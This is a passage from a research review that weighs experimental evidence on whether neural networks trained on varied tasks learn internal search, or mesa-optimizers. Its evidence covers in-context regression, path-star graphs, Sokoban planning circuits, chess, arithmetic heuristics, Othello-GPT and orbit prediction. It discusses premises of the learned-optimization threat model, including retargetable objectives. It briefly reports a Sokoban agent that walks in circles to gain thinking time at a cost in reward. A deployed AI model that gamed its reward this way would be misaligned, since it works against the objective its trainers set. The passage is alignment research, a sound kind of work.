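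Suppose the generalising program takes 4,000 bits and the memorising program takes 4,000 bits plus 100 for each urn. Suppose also that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 10, and the advantage of memorising shrinks as the number of urns grows, because a larger collection contains more urns that resemble any new one. The last two columns of the table give the number of steps after which memorising dominates, for two values of $\beta$.

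| Urns | Memorising program (bits) | Advantage in loss ($\Delta L$) | Steps to switch, $\beta = 0.5$ | Steps to switch, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,600 | 0.05 | 260 | 30 |
| 256 | 29,600 | 0.03 | 63,000 | 6,100 |
| 4,096 | 413,600 | 0.01 | 16 million | 1.1 million |

In a training run of 100,000 steps with $\beta = 0.5$, a network trained on 16 urns memorises almost at once. With 256 urns, it generalises for more than half of the run and then switches to memorising. With 4,096, it is still generalising at the end, so an experimenter who stopped there would see a threshold somewhere between 256 and 4,096 urns. The threshold would move if the run were longer. If there were so many urns that the two predictors gave nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ would approach zero and the network might never switch.

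To estimate the description lengths, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor, together with any table of tasks it needed. They fitted the three constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 sets of runs with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression outputs. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for the labelling task.

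Without the exponent $\beta$, the formula fit poorly because it penalised complexity much more than the transformers did. So the networks seemed to favour shorter programs, but less strongly than a simple count of bits would suggest.

The formula's measure of complexity also assumes a simple link between a program's length and the difficulty of building it in a transformer, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation. In three of the labelling experiments, networks with few training items memorised them even though the memorising and generalising programs were about equally long and had almost the same loss. Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. Copying a label from the input is apparently harder for a transformer than it looks in ordinary code. The maze solver with 50 separate copies of one step also shows how weak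 the link between length and difficulty can be.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) explains the same switch without measuring program length. A learner that estimates a rule from data incurs a penalty of roughly the number of quantities it has to estimate, divided by twice the number of balls it has seen. With 32 colours, the general counting rule belongs to a family with $32^2 = 1{,}024$ adjustable numbers, however many urns there are. Knowing 512 urns requires $512 \times 31 = 15{,}872$ numbers. After 100,000 balls, the penalties are about 0.005 for the general rule and 0.08 for the urns, so the general rule does better. After ten million balls, both penalties are below 0.001, and the more accurate predictions that come from knowing the urns outweigh the difference. The theory has no constants to fit, and one-layer transformers followed its predicted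 timing.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising". The network stores the urns, which it has to infer from the sequences, rather than the sequences. It then predicts correctly on new draws from those urns, which is a kind of generalisation. This matters for the first premise, that the tasks are too varied for stored responses, because the alternative to a general method in these experiments was storing the urns rather than a table of answers.

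### Why wider networks memorise more

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the part of each transformer layer that processes each position separately, the networks memorised more and needed more training tasks before they would generalise. In the formula, this corresponded to $\beta$ falling exponentially as the width grew. As the last column of the table shows, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 with 256 urns brings the switch to memorising forward from 63,000 steps to about 6,100.

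Raventós and colleagues had found something similar. In a small four-layer transformer, the threshold was between about 2,000 and 4,000 training tasks, and adding layers or widening the network's internal representation raised it. In the larger transformer, widening the representation did not change the threshold. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though the networks then performed worse.

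This complicates the claim that larger networks should favour general methods. If the tasks stay the same, a larger network has more room to store them and less need to compress them. But developers usually train larger networks on more data, and if the variety of tasks grows fast enough, it could outweigh the effect of size. None of these experiments can show which effect is stronger in a large language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

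Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained networks to classify scrambled images of handwritten digits from labelled examples in the input. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks went from memorising tasks, to identifying which known task they faced, to learning new tasks from the examples. Success at this last stage depended more on the size of the network's state, the working memory that holds what it has learned from the input so far, than on the number of weights. Transformers have an especially large state because they keep information about every position in the input. So extra working memory may help a network learn a general method, while extra weights may help it memorise, although widening a transformer often increases both.

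### Whether generalisation lasts

Raventós and colleagues thought that a network above the threshold would keep approaching ridge regression however long it trained. They extended some runs to two million steps and saw no reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks kept getting closer to ridge regression, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to switch to memorising eventually, perhaps after a very long time. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the switch is inevitable as the data grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

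In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for such a limit by examining the circuits involved. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for ten symbols.

The general method, which works for any chain, used a known circuit called an induction head. The first layer records, at each position, which symbol came just before. The second layer finds the positions where that previous symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols at those positions. If the current symbol is B, and A has followed B immediately three times and C has done so once, the circuit gives A a probability of about 75%.

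When memorising, the network instead turned each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers and averaged these lists into a summary that identified the chain. Later parts of the network used this summary to retrieve the stored probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. One was at about 94 chains, below which the network memorised the chains before an induction head could form. They trained 64 networks with the number of chains close to this threshold, varying only the random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity, which made memorising easier, raised it tenfold. The threshold therefore depended on which circuit formed first. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains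 there are, but memorising takes longer as chains are added, so variety helps the induction head form first.

When trained on between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network generalised at first and memorised later. The delay grew so steeply near 7,000 that Gibson and colleagues expect networks trained on more chains never to switch to memorising. They attribute this limit to the network's capacity to store and retrieve chains. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the summary, and removing one layer from the part that reads the summary reduced the limit by a factor of ten. This fits the finding that wider networks memorise more. It can also reconcile the views on long training, since the switch is inevitable only if the network has room for all its tasks.

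Both thresholds weaken the case that these experiments show a preference for simplicity. At the lower threshold, the network used the general method because it was quicker to learn. Simple methods may often be quick to learn, but some are not. Sparse parity, for example, has a short program that takes very long to learn. Above the upper threshold, the network used the general method because it couldn't store all the tasks, so this threshold supports the first premise more directly.

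*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) gives an exact solution for the whole course of training in a simplified one-layer network. The network's error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. But each training example has its own task, so the number of tasks and the amount of data grow together, and the result can't separate their effects.

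### Which kinds of variety help

Training on more tasks doesn't always improve performance on new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a simplified transformer's error when the training and test tasks come from different distributions. Suppose the training tasks vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Adding training tasks reduces the error on test tasks that vary in the same way, but can increase it on test tasks that lie mostly along a direction in which the training tasks hardly vary. The error can increase because the network learns the training distribution more precisely and applies what it learned to test tasks that don't follow that distribution.

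The effect of task variety also depends on the type of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which uses fixed features of the input, with one that can learn its own features. Training on more varied tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new tasks for both, but the kernel learner became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mostly improved on new ones.

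There is also evidence that variety can speed up training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a two-stage process in which the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster. It also proves that varied tasks can let a network succeed on tasks from regions where the training distribution had none. Both results depend on the tasks sharing some structure.

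All the experiments in this section have that feature. The same formula solves every regression task. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, different kinds of task need policies with nothing in common, so 33,000 regression tasks might count as only one kind. The experiments test whether variety leads a network to a shared method when a short one exists, but not what happens when the tasks have so little in common that only a search could handle them all.

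### Inference without a target

The general methods in these experiments are statistical formulas. Ridge regression is closely related to Sourbut's line-fitting formula, and like that formula, it doesn't compare candidates. The counting rule for urns and the induction head don't compare candidates either, so none of these three methods is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

On paper, the memorising predictor looks more like a search than the general method does, because it scores every known task by how well it fits the examples and gives the most weight to the best. So as the number of tasks grew, the networks moved from a predictor defined by comparing candidates toward one that applies a formula. The memorising predictor's resemblance to search may not extend to the network's internal computation. The memorising circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced averages its evidence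 into one summary and doesn't appear to try the chains one at a time. Even so, the networks did not move toward search when they shifted from stored tasks to a general method.

Gibson and colleagues did find a part that they could swap, the network's summary of which chain the symbols came from. When they took this summary from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain. This doesn't show that a learned search takes its target as a separable input, as the fifth premise claims, because the network's task is still to predict the next symbol. The swap is like replacing a route-finding program's map and keeping the destination. The swappable part also belonged to the memorising circuit, so a network can have a separable component without having learned a general method.

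## Experiments on tasks that seem to require search

A network could solve every regression or urn task with one formula, so it had little need to learn to search. Mazes, box-pushing puzzles and chess are harder to solve this way because the best first move depends on what happens several moves later, and a bad move can be impossible to undo. If training on varied, hard tasks leads networks to search, it should do so on problems like these.

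### A simple look-ahead task that training misses

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports the clearest failure, on a task that looks trivial. The task uses "path-star" graphs, in which several arms of equal length extend from a central point. The network receives the list of connections in random order, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and has to write out the points along that arm. It could follow every arm outward and pick the one that reaches the given end point. It could also work back from the end point to the centre, which involves no choices because every point has only one point before it.

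Every standard model tested failed, including small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and the recurrent model Mamba. The models fitted as many as 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time.

The cause was the usual way of training language models, which is to predict each word from the correct text before it. Suppose the right path is 4, 17, 62, 8, 35, where 4 is the centre. When the network has to predict 62, it has already been given 17, so it only needs to find the connection that leads out of 17. The same shortcut gives 8 and 35. Only 17 requires looking ahead, because the centre connects to every arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they started the trained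 networks on a wrong arm, the networks nearly always followed it to its end.

Once the network can predict the later points with the shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from its errors on the first point, and a partly correct method does not reduce those errors. Suppose that finding the first point takes five correct lookups in a row, and that the network could learn any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the 100,000 possible combinations works, and the others do no better than guessing, so gradient descent cannot improve the network gradually. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) relates the difficulty to that of learning parity, another task with a short program that is hard to find through training.

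Bachmann and Nagarajan made the task learnable by reversing the answer, so that networks wrote the path from the goal back to the centre. Even networks with random starting weights learned this version. But it needs only one lookup per output, so it doesn't show that a network can do all the lookups before its first output. A harder test replaced the part of the answer already written with dummy symbols, forcing the network to work out the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the networks couldn't fit even the training data. They succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the points near the goal first, as one would expect if they were working backward.

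The argument for learned search fails here at its fourth premise, that gradient descent can find a search procedure and the network can run it. The failure also limits what varied training data can do. The networks trained on 200,000 differently labelled graphs, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that an infinite supply wouldn't help, because the shortcut works on every graph.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirmed that ordinary next-token training still performs at chance on the original task. Several changes to training fix this, however. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved the task by training the network to predict missing parts of the text in any order. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next word. That method worked on every path-star graph tested, including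 some on which three rival methods based on predicting several words at once failed.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got better results from predicting several words at once than from predicting one, both on path-finding and on number and logic puzzles. They also proved that a simplified two-layer transformer trained this way on star graphs learns to attend to the end point first and then trace the path backward. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which don't have to write an answer from left to right, also exploit the easier direction.

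The repairs mostly teach a network to solve the task without searching. It can trace the path back from the goal through a chain of lookups, without ever comparing one arm with another. The path-star experiments are good evidence about which solutions gradient descent can fail to find, but they do little to show that it learns to search once the obstacle is removed.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tests a fix on problems with less convenient structure. At chosen points, the transformer feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps before it outputs a word, and training compares those steps with the words that actually come next. The method substantially beat the alternatives on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task. It gives the network both a form of recurrence and a training signal about the future, so the gain can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

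### Graphs on which shortcuts fail

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) removed the shortcuts from the data and kept the training method much the same. Their networks received a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and had to name only the next point on a route from the start to the goal. They measured an example's difficulty by its look-ahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network must explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

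Most random graphs are easy because they typically require a look-ahead of only one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples did badly even at a look-ahead of five. Saparov and colleagues then built a "balanced" set of graphs, in which every look-ahead was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. When trained on this set, the same network was almost perfect on all the test sets.

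Both networks had a practically endless supply of different graphs, so the amount of variety can't explain the difference. It came from how often a shortcut would fail. In the maze calculation, too, a general solver becomes worthwhile only when there are enough mazes that wall-following can't solve.

A third network, trained on star graphs, did reasonably well even on balanced ones. Two differences in the setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with Bachmann and Nagarajan's. The network had to predict only the next point, so it had no partly revealed path to exploit, and the arms varied in length. Short arms need few lookups, and a network that has learned to handle them may be able to extend the method to longer ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also re-examined whether next-token prediction itself caused the original failure.

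To see what the successful network had learned, Saparov and colleagues altered its internal connections one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer. On most of the inputs they examined, they found that the network used a method they call path merging. For each point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer joins sets that overlap, working on all the points at once. If point 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, the next layer records that 1 can reach 5.

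At best, the distance covered doubles with every layer, so six layers are enough for a route of 50 steps. The simple maze solver needed 50 layers for the same distance. A forward pass can therefore search further than that example suggested, if training finds an algorithm that suits the architecture. The trained network fell short of this doubling because it often joined smaller sets than it could have. A version trained on look-aheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

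Path merging is a search in the sense that it considers many possibilities and chooses one that meets a criterion, although it does not try routes one at a time. It is also retargetable, since the goal is one of its inputs. This is little evidence for the fifth premise, that a learned search takes its target as a separable input, because the experimenters supplied the goal separately and changed it with every example.

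Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with different random starting weights for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. When they fixed the graph size at 31 points and enlarged the network, bigger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no clear tendency to find the good one sooner. Letting the network write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but large graphs remained difficult.

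They concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search, whatever their size. They were extrapolating a long way from very small networks, and they acknowledged that much larger ones might learn to search. Later results are more mixed. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) had networks learn the connections from separate training examples instead of reading them in the input, and found that success depends on the kind of graph.

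Recent proofs also show that training can produce search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) covers depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, and shows how extra layers make the search more efficient. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a network that has to explore a tree by acting, without seeing the tree in advance or being told when to turn back. These results rule out the general claim that gradient descent can't find search, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary training.

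### Learning to plan in Sokoban

The best evidence for a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes. The agents had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. They learned from rewards for finishing a level and for putting boxes on targets, with a small penalty for every step.

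The best agent stores its working memory as grids of numbers that line up with the board. Three layers update these grids, and each applies one small rule at every square. The three layers run in sequence three times before each move, and the grids carry over to the next move. The agent can therefore learn a routine once and use it anywhere on the board and many times in a game. Most transformers lack this kind of reuse within a forward pass.

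| Agent | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| Deep network without recurrence (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Agent with built-in simulation of future moves (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent, without the grid shape (LSTM) | 5% | 74% |
| Agent with a built-in tree structure (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |

Recurrence alone doesn't account for the result, since the recurrent network without grids did much worse than the deep network with no recurrence. Guez and colleagues also replaced the three layers run three times per move with nine different layers run once. That agent learned more slowly but ended at about the same level, and it solved more of the harder puzzles (94% against 91.5%). A memory shaped like the problem seems to have mattered at least as much as repeating the same weights. The agents with hand-designed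 planning structures did poorly in comparison.

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the main agent did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller agent with one layer and one repeat did 33.5 points worse. In the in-context learning experiments, by contrast, wider networks memorised more. The main Sokoban agent had more weights than the smaller one, but it also did about three times as much computation per move, and the extra computation may explain why it generalised better.

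Agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved fewer levels, even among those they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large collection contains a natural progression from easy puzzles to hard ones, while a small one has gaps. If they are right, variety helps training reach a solution as well as making memorising harder. It therefore supports both the first premise, that the tasks are too varied and hard for stored responses, and the fourth.

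The agents also performed well on puzzles that differed from their training. The main agent was trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the experimenters made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The delay didn't change the board, so a fixed table of responses would have gained nothing from it.

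Still, a hand-written tree search guided by a small trained network did better on the hardest levels when it had enough time. It solved 94% of them in ten hours, while the nine-layer agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of evaluation.

### What the Sokoban network computes

A clever set of heuristics might produce both good performance and a gain from thinking time, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's memory at each square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which became steadily more accurate during five forced thinking steps.

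A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the network's memory would change the agent's behavior. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They altered the memory to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most about a third of cases, so the network was evidently acting on the routes in its memory.

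Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such probes could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers explained this as a learned way to get more computing time. The agent's plan improves faster than usual during these detours, and making it take six thinking steps before it moves eliminates about three quarters of the early ones.

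However, a network can have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues counted a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. They found no sign that the network gave each plan a value. The levels on which it needed more thinking steps also did not match those on which A* has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly.

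A year later, an overlapping team traced much of the circuit and came to a different view in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that certain grids each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square in the "right" grid means a box there will move right. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target, until the two paths meet.

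When a route runs into a wall, negative values from the wall travel back along the route and weaken it, and a different route can then take over. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. In one level, a route growing backward from the target went up a corridor and hit a wall, and the network then abandoned it and took another turning. When the researchers changed the wall's negative values to positive ones, the network kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall.

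The network's ability to solve levels depends mostly on these parts. Erasing the stored values in the 59 grids that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. Four more networks trained from different starting weights developed the same main components.

The 2025 paper calls the agent a mesa-optimizer and concludes that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment do exist. The network considers alternative routes, rejects those that fail and settles on one that works, so it is searching in the loose sense. Hubinger and colleagues' requirement of an explicitly represented objective is harder to satisfy. Training penalised every step, and the agent usually takes the shortest route, but nothing in the route grids measures length. The network favours short routes because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed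 this by planting two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one.

One part of the agent's goal, a preference for short routes, is not represented separately. It follows from how fast marks spread across the grid. Another part, the location of the targets, is easy to change because the agent reads it from the board in every level. A third part, the rule that boxes belong on targets, is built into the weights that start routes at target squares, and these experiments did not try to replace it. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the agent's route to its usual goal. They support the claim that people can edit a learned plan, which is weaker than the fifth premise.

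The planner also does worse on boards larger than those it was trained on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a new output stage so that it could play on boards of any size. In a public collection, it solved 221 of the 486 puzzles that were no larger than its training boards, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both height and width. In a zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to a width of 15 squares and failed from 16 on, however long it was allowed to compute.

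The later analysis showed that this limit arises because the marks fade as a route gets longer, and training had never required very long routes. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain the routes raised the limit in the zigzag to 25 squares. Larger increases could make the plans chaotic. The network had learned a method that works beyond its training problems, but its range was tuned to those problems.

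These results also bear on the worry that half of a search algorithm may be useless. The mechanism that makes directions compete appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. In Sokoban, a three-square route can still guide a box to a nearby target and earn a reward, and slightly longer routes solve slightly harder levels. The path-star task offers no such intermediate rewards. This difference may explain why gradient descent found a planner in Sokoban but missed a simpler algorithm on the path-star task, though no experiment has varied only the size of the intermediate rewards.

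It is less clear whether other designs would learn something similar. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Using search to train a network that plays without it

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, put an explicit search into the training process. Their program is a variant of A* that works on pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and always explores the pair with the highest value of

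$$f(s,a) = g(s) + w\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken so far, $Q(s,a)$ is a network's estimate of minus the number remaining, and $w$ sets how much weight the estimate gets. The network learns from examples produced by each search, and its improved estimates make the next search faster.

After training, the network can often do without the search and take the action it rates highest. A network trained on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks solved problems with 488. The method also improved results on Sokoban, though the researchers don't expect any compact policy to be perfect there, because the puzzle is computationally intractable in general. An accurate estimate of the distance to the goal would be enough to explain the network's success on block-stacking, though it may do some look-ahead internally. Amortised optimization, in which a network learns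 during training to produce solutions that would otherwise require a search, can generalise to much larger problems when problems of every size share the same structure.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran a larger experiment, on chess, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took positions from 10 million online games and used the engine Stockfish to score the possible moves, which gave about 15 billion training examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these scores. During a game, it scores every legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score, without a separate program searching ahead. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, well within the grandmaster range.

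The chess model fails in ways that search would have helped prevent. Because it sees only the current position, it can't tell when the game is about to end in a draw by repetition. In winning positions, it may rate many moves as almost equally certain to win, then switch between them without finishing the game. It also remained weaker than the engine used to train it.

A network that runs without an external search program might still search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. On puzzles with one clearly best line, a simple probe could read off the network's own best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the information stored at that move's destination square also made the network worse at choosing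 the first move. So the network takes some future moves into account within a forward pass. However, looking a few steps ahead along one strong line need not involve comparing many lines, and Bush and colleagues note that this work doesn't investigate a wider ability to plan.

Chess therefore weakens the inference that a network trained on a hard, varied task will learn a general search. Chess has far too many positions to memorise, but a network can become very strong with learned judgement and perhaps a little look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues' findings at most partly confirm Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that such a network would plausibly have to learn something like a search.

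More training can replace some of the search an agent does when choosing a move. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using agents that played the board game Hex by combining a trained network with a tree search. He varied the amount of computation used for training and for each move. With ten times as much training computation, an agent could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. For example, if an agent needed to examine 600 positions per move, one with ten times the training would need to examine about 40.

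Training happens once, but search runs on every move, so training is a better use of computation for an agent that will play millions of games, and search is better for one that must solve a single very hard problem. Jones wrote the search himself, so his result doesn't show whether gradient descent would produce it. He did measure a trade-off that Hubinger and colleagues could only model abstractly, and found that training and search were largely interchangeable in his experiments. A trained network under pressure to use its fixed computation well could rely on search to many different degrees.

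## Networks found to rely on heuristics, and attempts to change their targets

Chess has no known short method for quickly finding the best move, so a network that plays by learned judgement hasn't failed to learn a simpler solution. Arithmetic does have short methods, taught in schools, which work for any two numbers and take far less space than a list of answers. If training favoured compact general methods wherever they exist, language models that can do arithmetic should contain methods like these.

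### Arithmetic with overlapping rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, using short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find out which parts of a model mattered. They replaced one part's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, with its activations on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

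In Llama3-8B, the model examined most closely, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and the later layers turn them into an answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the test problems. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's score for the numbers in that range. The researchers wrote these patterns as rules, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most were largely the ones the rule covered. The rules fitted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

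Loose rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. In the real models, each neuron adds a little to the scores of the numbers it promotes, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

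The 96% figure describes the whole circuit, including the parts that copy the numbers, so it doesn't measure how much the rules explain. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. Switching off all the neurons that implemented one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The drop was partial because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

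As far as the researchers could tell, the rules did not replace an earlier method. They examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from training step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. In each copy, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Other researchers have found more orderly mechanisms, such as separate pathways for each digit, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the question as open. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. These models also read 226 as a single symbol, while the school method works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads single digits might work differently.

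### Othello, square by square

In the board game Othello, players flip a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

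*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network works out the state of the board. One neuron follows the rule that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Other neurons recognise arrangements that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and in three layers the researchers found neurons that identified 75% of them almost perfectly. They could not rule out that a single short algorithm operates alongside these rules.

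A reader of the report argued that local rules may be close to the best a transformer can do at tracking an Othello board. A person updates a mental board after every move, but Othello-GPT finishes working out the board for one position only in its later layers, which is too late for the early layers to use when they process the next move. A program with a loop would be shorter, but this network can't run it in a forward pass.

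Many rules can also be hard to distinguish from one method. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules that each specify a square, a direction and a number of pieces to flip. These rules are local, but they all follow one pattern. A transformer that had to learn a separate copy of one method for every square would also appear to contain many local rules.

### Orbits without Newton's law

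Newton's law of gravitation is a very compact general method. The force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

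If the network relied on Newton's law, a little further training should have taught it to predict forces. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it on a small sample of forces from our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used software to find a formula that matched its predictions. The software found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

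Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had assembled heuristics for each task. The formulas are good evidence that the network didn't apply one law of force. But they describe its predictions on a new task, so they don't identify how it predicted orbits in the original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest a different explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate forces. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it received and tested which quantities they could read from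 its activations.

| Past positions in the input | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can calculate a planet's velocity from two recent positions, then use the velocity and the force to predict the next position. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. This network also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

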